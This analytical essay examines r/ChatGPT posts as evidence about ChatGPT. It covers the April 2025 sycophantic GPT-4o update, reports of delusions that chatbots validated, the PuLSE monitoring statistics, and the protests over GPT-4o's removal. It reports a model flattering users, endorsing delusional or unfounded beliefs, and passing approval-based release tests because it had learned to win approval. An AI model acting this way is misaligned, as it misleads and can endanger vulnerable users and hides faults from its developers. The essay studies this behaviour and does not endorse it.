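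The same users could give flattering replies a thumbs-up and still complain about flattery on Reddit. A thumbs-up records how someone felt about one reply, usually just after reading it. People often like agreement, and a user who has just been told he is a prophet may well approve of the reply. Someone who writes a complaint has stepped back from the conversation and can explain that the praise is false or dangerous, and other people can read the exchange and judge it for themselves.

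OpenAI's release tests missed the problem partly because they relied on similar evidence. In an A/B test, the company gives a new version to a small group of users and compares it with the old one on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two replies and patterns of use. The people who tried the April version seemed to like it, but a model that has learned to win approval is likely to pass a test that measures approval. The results of automated tests also looked good. The tests that could block a release focused on direct harm by malicious users, and none of the tests OpenAI ran before deployment specifically tracked sycophancy.

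Some expert testers on OpenAI's staff had warned that the model "felt" slightly off, though they didn't identify sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI weighed this against good quantitative results and released the update, which it later described as "the wrong call". It promised to treat personality and reliability problems as reasons to block a release, give more weight to hands-on testing, add tests for sycophancy and announce even small updates.

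Joanne Jang, then OpenAI's head of model behaviour, took questions about the update in an AMA on r/ChatGPT. She admitted that the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used people's feedback, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025). Her answer agrees with OpenAI's two official explanations, which focus on training. Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, had given another cause on X, writing that the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects. Both accounts can be true, and OpenAI's emergency change on Sunday night was to the system prompt.

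The rollback removed one bad version but did not solve the general problem. Sanmi Koyejo, a Stanford researcher quoted by Georgetown Law, told Fortune that a full solution would need substantial changes to how companies develop and train models. Georgetown Law added that, by the end of July 2025, OpenAI had neither published technical details of its fixes nor arranged for outside verification.

### The forum as an alarm

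The timing makes it hard to credit r/ChatGPT with the rollback. Altman conceded on X that same weekend that GPT-4o had become "too sycophantic and annoying" (quoted in Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*). Users were complaining on Reddit and X at the same time, and most reports of the Reddit posts don't name a subreddit. OpenAI mentions only "early usage and internal signals, including user feedback". Public examples probably made the company act faster, and some of the most memorable came from Reddit. Jang's AMA came after the rollback had begun, so it helped explain the decision but could not have caused it.

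Some Reddit users had also complained much earlier, at the start of 2025, about a "praise bias" that made critical feedback impossible to get, according to SiliconANGLE. If OpenAI had taken those posts seriously, it would have had months to add a test for sycophancy. But such complaints are not much use as a warning, because somebody on r/ChatGPT is always saying that the model has got worse. Dai and colleagues found that posts in which users perceived a recent drop in quality made up 3.0% of the total over three years. The share was 3.9% in November 2023, when users were calling GPT-4 lazy, and 5.0% in November 2025, but the trend was not statistically significant after correction. On a median day, those shares amount to four or five posts.

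Monthly averages can also hide a brief surge. If the share of such complaints tripled from 3% to 9% for four days, then returned to normal, the average for a 30-day month would rise only to 3.8%, slightly below the figure for November 2023. Dai and colleagues also don't include flattery in the topics they report, so someone watching only their list could have missed what the April posts had in common.

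Complaints are a more useful warning when many people suddenly describe the same fault, preferably with the prompt and reply attached. The April 2025 posts came close to this. Within days of a release, separate users showed GPT-4o approving of things no sensible adviser would, and OpenAI's staff could try similar prompts themselves. The "lazy" complaints were specific but built up over weeks, and the mid-2023 complaints were mostly too vague to act on.

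Users can also mean different things by "worse". Among posts about attachment to ChatGPT or its companionship, 6.6% also mentioned a recent drop in quality, more than twice the overall rate, compared with 1.0% of posts about using it for therapy. For some users who posted about attachment or companionship, the model may have been as capable as before but no longer sounded like the one they knew.

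## Attachment to GPT-4o and the protest at its removal

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, and around that time posts about relying on ChatGPT emotionally began to make up a growing share of r/ChatGPT. When OpenAI removed the model in August 2025, users protested, and the company restored it within days. Users protested again when OpenAI retired it in February 2026, but the company did not bring it back.

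### Therapy and attachment

Dai and colleagues use "emotional engagement" to label posts about therapy, companionship, romance and similar uses of ChatGPT. They grouped these topics partly because posts often touched on several of them, and partly because their shares rose at similar times.

| Topic | Share of posts, January 2023 | Share in November 2025, or at an earlier peak | Release at which the trend bent |
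|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support or therapy | 0.7% | 3.0% | GPT-4o, May 2024 |
| Attachment or companionship | 0.6% | 3.8% (April 2025) | GPT-4o, May 2024 |
| Naming ChatGPT | 0.5% | 1.4% (April 2025) | None |
| Romantic relationships with AI | 0.4% | 0.9% | None |
| AI consciousness or sentience | 1.5% | 2.8% (April 2025) | Advanced Voice Mode, July 2024 |
| Long poetic texts by the chatbot | 1.0% | 6.8% (April 2025) | Advanced Voice Mode, July 2024 |

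The first four topics passed the test for a trend over the whole period, and the last two did not. On a median day, 3.0% is about three posts.

People were already writing about therapy and attachment in March 2023, so neither began with GPT-4o. The model may also not be responsible for the whole rise. ChatGPT's memory feature had arrived a few weeks before GPT-4o. If people confided more in a chatbot that remembered them, the fitted line would probably bend at GPT-4o's release even without any effect from the new model.

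One might expect the therapy posts and the attachment posts to come from the same people, but mostly they didn't. Of 2,253 posts about therapy and 2,926 about attachment, only 364 were about both. That is still over seven times the 48 or so that chance alone would produce, so the topics are related, but about five in six therapy posts expressed no attachment. The two kinds of post also differed in what else they mentioned (this table leaves out the 364):

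| Also in the post | All posts | Therapy | Attachment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A personal story of positive impact | 1.8% | 20% | 4.9% |
| Privacy concerns | 1.6% | 3.5% | 0.4% |
| A name for ChatGPT | 0.8% | 0.4% | 3.6% |
| AI sentience | 1.8% | 0.8% | 6.2% |

People who wrote about therapy seem to have treated ChatGPT as a service that held sensitive records about them. Those who wrote about attachment more often gave it a name and wondered whether it was conscious, and they rarely worried about privacy. That may be why they were more likely to complain that its quality had dropped.

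### A test that could run every day

Dai and colleagues also asked whether someone watching the forum at the time could have spotted the rise. Their monitoring method, PuLSE, tests whether a topic's share of posts has risen more than 5% above its past average. The 5% is relative, so a topic that averaged 2.0% of posts only has to pass 2.1%.

The difficulty is that anyone who checks every day has many chances to be wrong. If a test gives a false alarm 10% of the time, and someone runs it on 20 separate batches of posts, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. PuLSE gets around this by turning the test into a series of bets. An imaginary gambler starts with one dollar and bets each day that the topic's share will be above the threshold:

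Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ · (1 + λₜ · (xₜ − m))

Here Wₜ is the gambler's money after day t, xₜ is the topic's share of that day's posts, and m is 1.05 times the past average. The gambler must choose the size of the bet, λₜ, between 0 and 1 before seeing the day's posts. If the topic's expected share is no higher than m, no betting strategy makes money on average. In that case, by Ville's inequality, the chance that the gambler ever turns one dollar into ten is at most one in ten. PuLSE therefore raises an alert at ten dollars, which keeps the risk of a false alarm to at most 10% even after years of daily checks.

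Someone who tracks three topics has to divide that 10% among them, so each topic needs thirty dollars. In a test that started at GPT-4o's release, the therapy topic would have raised an alert on 20 October 2024 if tracked alone, on 29 October as one of three topics, and in mid-December as one of 64.

The five-month wait is long because the bets on a rare topic are small. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a topic's share of posts rises from 2% to 4%. Even at the largest allowed bet, the gambler gains only 1.9% a day and needs about six months to turn one dollar into thirty.

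The October date also depends on hindsight, because Dai and colleagues chose to test therapy when they already knew that the topic had grown. Gratitude towards ChatGPT would have raised an alert at about the same time, and few people would have regarded that as a warning. With three topics tracked, the broader topic of medical and psychological advice would not have raised an alert until early 2025. The team's first set of topics, built from posts up to March 2023, raised no alert about therapy because its version of the topic matched later posts too poorly.

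OpenAI also needed an alert less than outsiders did. Its system card for GPT-4o, a safety document from August 2024, already had a section on emotional reliance and described language from users that might suggest a bond with the model. Altman wrote a year later that the company had been tracking such use "for the past year or so". PuLSE could have shown outsiders that the habit was spreading on r/ChatGPT six months before the flattering update drew attention to GPT-4o's behaviour, though not whether the habit was harmful.

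### "ChatGPT induced psychosis"

In spring 2025, a thread on r/ChatGPT called "Chatgpt induced psychosis" collected stories of people whose partners or relatives seemed to have lost touch with reality. According to NDTV's summary, one man was convinced that ChatGPT had revealed the secrets of the universe to him, and it treated him as a messiah. Rolling Stone interviewed people with such stories and published an article in May, the earliest press report of ChatGPT-induced psychosis that Dai and colleagues know of.

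The story spread quickly. Tangermann's *ChatGPT Users Are Developing Bizarre Delusions* retold it for Futurism. The OECD's *ChatGPT-Induced Religious Psychosis Sparks Mental Health Concerns* (2025), an entry in an international register of AI incidents, cited the Reddit testimonies and the Rolling Stone article. These reports all go back to the same thread and the same interviews, so they don't independently confirm the story. The Wall Street Journal, Wired and the New York Times later published their own articles on the subject.

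Rolling Stone reporter Miles Klee came to prefer the word "delusion" to "psychosis" because some of those affected had no diagnosis of a psychotic illness. In *AI Prophets and Spiritual Delusions*, a KQED podcast episode, he described a man whose wife said he became almost unrecognisable within weeks of starting to use ChatGPT around 2023. If her dates are right, the April 2025 update that made ChatGPT more flattering can't have caused his case, though it may have made others worse.

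Accounts like hers show that families were frightened and that some chatbots' replies encouraged strange beliefs, but they can't show whether the beliefs or the encouragement came first. A person who is becoming manic may sleep less, talk more and spend all night with a chatbot, and a spouse could think the chatbot had caused the mania. Nate Sharadin, a fellow at the Center for AI Safety, suggested to Rolling Stone that people with existing tendencies now had a partner who was always available to share their delusions.

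Relatives and friends told many of these stories. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) examined 185 reports that people had sent to a support group, roughly half of them about someone else. Clinicians noted a loss of insight more often in the second-hand reports, by 38 percentage points. People in the middle of a delusion often don't recognise it, so few of them would start a thread about it, and readers of r/ChatGPT mostly get the story from someone who saw only part of the conversations.

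The clinicians found signs of delusions in 102 of the 185 reports, and in about half of those the chatbot had validated the beliefs. Four reports described a suicide. About two-thirds of all the reports involved ChatGPT, which may only reflect its popularity. Most of the reported harms began between April and September 2025, soon after the flattering update and a change that let ChatGPT draw on past chats. Chatbot use was also growing at the time. Morrin and colleagues treat the reports as an early signal, not evidence of cause or frequency. Everyone in the sample had come forward to report harm, and the clinicians agreed only moderately about who was deluded.

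Noshin and Sultana (2026), in *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT*, collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from r/ChatGPT, dated July to December 2025, and estimated that 2.56% of the discussion concerned delusions. They found the posts by searching for 73 words related to flattery, so the estimate covers conversations about flattery and similar subjects, not the whole forum. Some of the cases they describe are milder and arguably more convincing. One user told ChatGPT about a conflict with a colleague, and it endorsed every suspicion. The user, who could compare the advice with what had really happened, later realised that the conflict was mostly imaginary.

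OpenAI, which has access to the conversations, estimated in 2025 that 0.07% of its weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) calculates that this was about 560,000 people out of 800 million. That is enough people to matter even if the condition is rare among users, but the estimate doesn't show how many of them would have been ill without ChatGPT.

Many more posters on r/ChatGPT say that the chatbot helped them. One in five therapy posts included a personal story of positive impact. Among all posts with such stories, the share about mental health rose from 14% before GPT-4o to 41% afterwards, while the share about productivity stayed at 23%. These accounts have the same weakness as the alarming ones, since someone who felt better after a month of talking to ChatGPT might have recovered without it. A commenter with schizophrenia who was stable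 on medication, quoted by Tangermann, worried that in a relapse ChatGPT would keep affirming psychotic thoughts because it couldn't recognise that something was wrong.

### The week of GPT-5

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT without notice. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that staff asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy during the launch presentation. A thread on r/ChatGPT called "GPT-5 is horrible" soon had thousands of upvotes.

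Altman and his colleagues held an AMA on the forum the next day, and users filled it with requests for GPT-4o. Altman blamed part of the bad first impression on the autoswitcher, which had failed on launch day and made GPT-5 seem less intelligent than it was. Repairing it would send hard questions to the slower model again, but it couldn't bring back GPT-4o's manner. Altman also promised to restore GPT-4o for ChatGPT Plus subscribers. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* (2026) dates the reversal to within 24 hours of the launch. By 12 August, GPT-4o was back for all paid users.

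From 7 to 14 August, Dai and colleagues counted 4,898 posts on r/ChatGPT, about five times the usual number. Three complaints stood out:

| Complaint | Posts | Share of the week's posts |
|---|---|---|
| Frustration with or hatred of a version of the product | 598 | 12.2% |
| The removal of GPT-4o and loss of control | 552 | 11.3% |
| Lost, deleted or missing conversations | 370 | 7.6% |
| At least one of these | 1,332 | 27.2% |

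Of the 1,332 posts, 406 (30.5%) involved emotional engagement. Only 164 of those, or 12% of all the posts, had the therapy or attachment label. The team added the other 242 because they expressed grief over lost conversations, described a companion-like relationship or criticised emotional limits on the models. Even with those included, more than two-thirds of the complaints were about something else, so the protest was not simply people mourning a companion.

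Dai and colleagues contrast the 30.5% with an OpenAI figure from *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), which reported that only about 1.9% of messages concerned companionship or social and emotional issues. They take the gap as some evidence of how much this use matters to people. That is plausible, but the two numbers can't be compared directly, because OpenAI's figure is a share of all messages, whereas the other is a share of complaints on one forum, in a week when a model that people were attached to had just disappeared. A share of messages can also understate how many people use ChatGPT this way, since many of them may use it mostly for other things. If 100 people send 50 messages each, and 20 of them devote five messages to their personal troubles, only 2% of the messages are about personal troubles, even though 20% of the people sent some.

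The protest on X had a similar mixture of motives. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) examined 1,482 English posts with the hashtag #keep4o from 6 to 14 August. About 27% expressed attachment to the model and 13% described depending on it for work; some did both. One person had used GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business and called its sudden loss a huge blow. Many objected above all to having no choice, and Lai argues that this turned private grievances into a protest about users' rights. However, the posts came from only 381 accounts, and people who write for an audience may exaggerate their grief.

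Wu notes that OpenAI presented GPT-5 as an improvement on GPT-4o because it reduced "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance", so users who found GPT-5 cold may have noticed a deliberate change. It is less clear how the models differed. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested users' claim that GPT-4o's successors had lost their empathy, and rejected it.

This is the clearest case of protest changing what OpenAI did. OpenAI later said in its retirement notice (OpenAI, 2026) that it restored GPT-4o after "clear feedback from a subset of Plus and Pro users", who wanted more time to move their work to a new model and liked GPT-4o's warmth. The AMA let r/ChatGPT users address Altman directly at the right moment, but users were making the same demand on X, and OpenAI did not say which users it had listened to.

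### The second removal

OpenAI published that notice on 29 January 2026 and retired GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT 15 days later, on 13 February. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 now offered more personality and let users adjust the models' warmth and enthusiasm. It also said the earlier feedback had helped shape both models.

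ChatGPT had over 800 million weekly users, so even 0.1% probably represents several hundred thousand people. If OpenAI counted everyone, the total includes users on the free plan, who had not been able to choose GPT-4o since August. If one user in twenty paid, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the choice, which is still a small minority.

Wu collected 61,846 original #keep4o posts on X from August 2025 to March 2026. Daily posts peaked around the model's retirement in February. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its replies, and 29% users' rights. Only 2% of posts with enough text to classify were mainly about alternatives. When GPT-4o was retired, it had been in ChatGPT for 641 days and the default model for 451 of them.

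The reaction on r/ChatGPT is harder to measure, because the Berkeley study's posts end in November 2025. The campaign on X can't substitute for it, because its 6,270 accounts wrote almost ten posts each on average, far more than people on r/ChatGPT usually do. A hashtag also selects people who already agree with the cause, and nobody on X could downvote their posts.

Some users built their own substitutes for GPT-4o, as *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported three days before the retirement. OpenAI still offered GPT-4o to developers through its API, but on 17 February it withdrew the API version that had followed the one in ChatGPT. The newest fixed version left dated from November 2024, so even users with the technical skill could not get back exactly the model they had known.

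OpenAI cited low usage and its newer models but did not otherwise explain why it held firm this time. In August, the removal had surprised all users on the same day, and people who had lost a writing tool or a chat history complained alongside people who had lost a companion. By February, most users had moved on, and the rest had had some warning. The company also faced lawsuits over users' deaths, which gave it a reason to want an especially agreeable model gone. In November 2025, at least one member of its technical staff, who posts as roon, had publicly called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" and hoped that it would die soon.

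OpenAI also retired GPT-5.1 on 11 March, according to its help page *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. GPT-5.1 was one of the two newer models whose personality was supposed to make GPT-4o unnecessary. Anyone who switched to it on the day GPT-4o was removed could use it for only 26 days.
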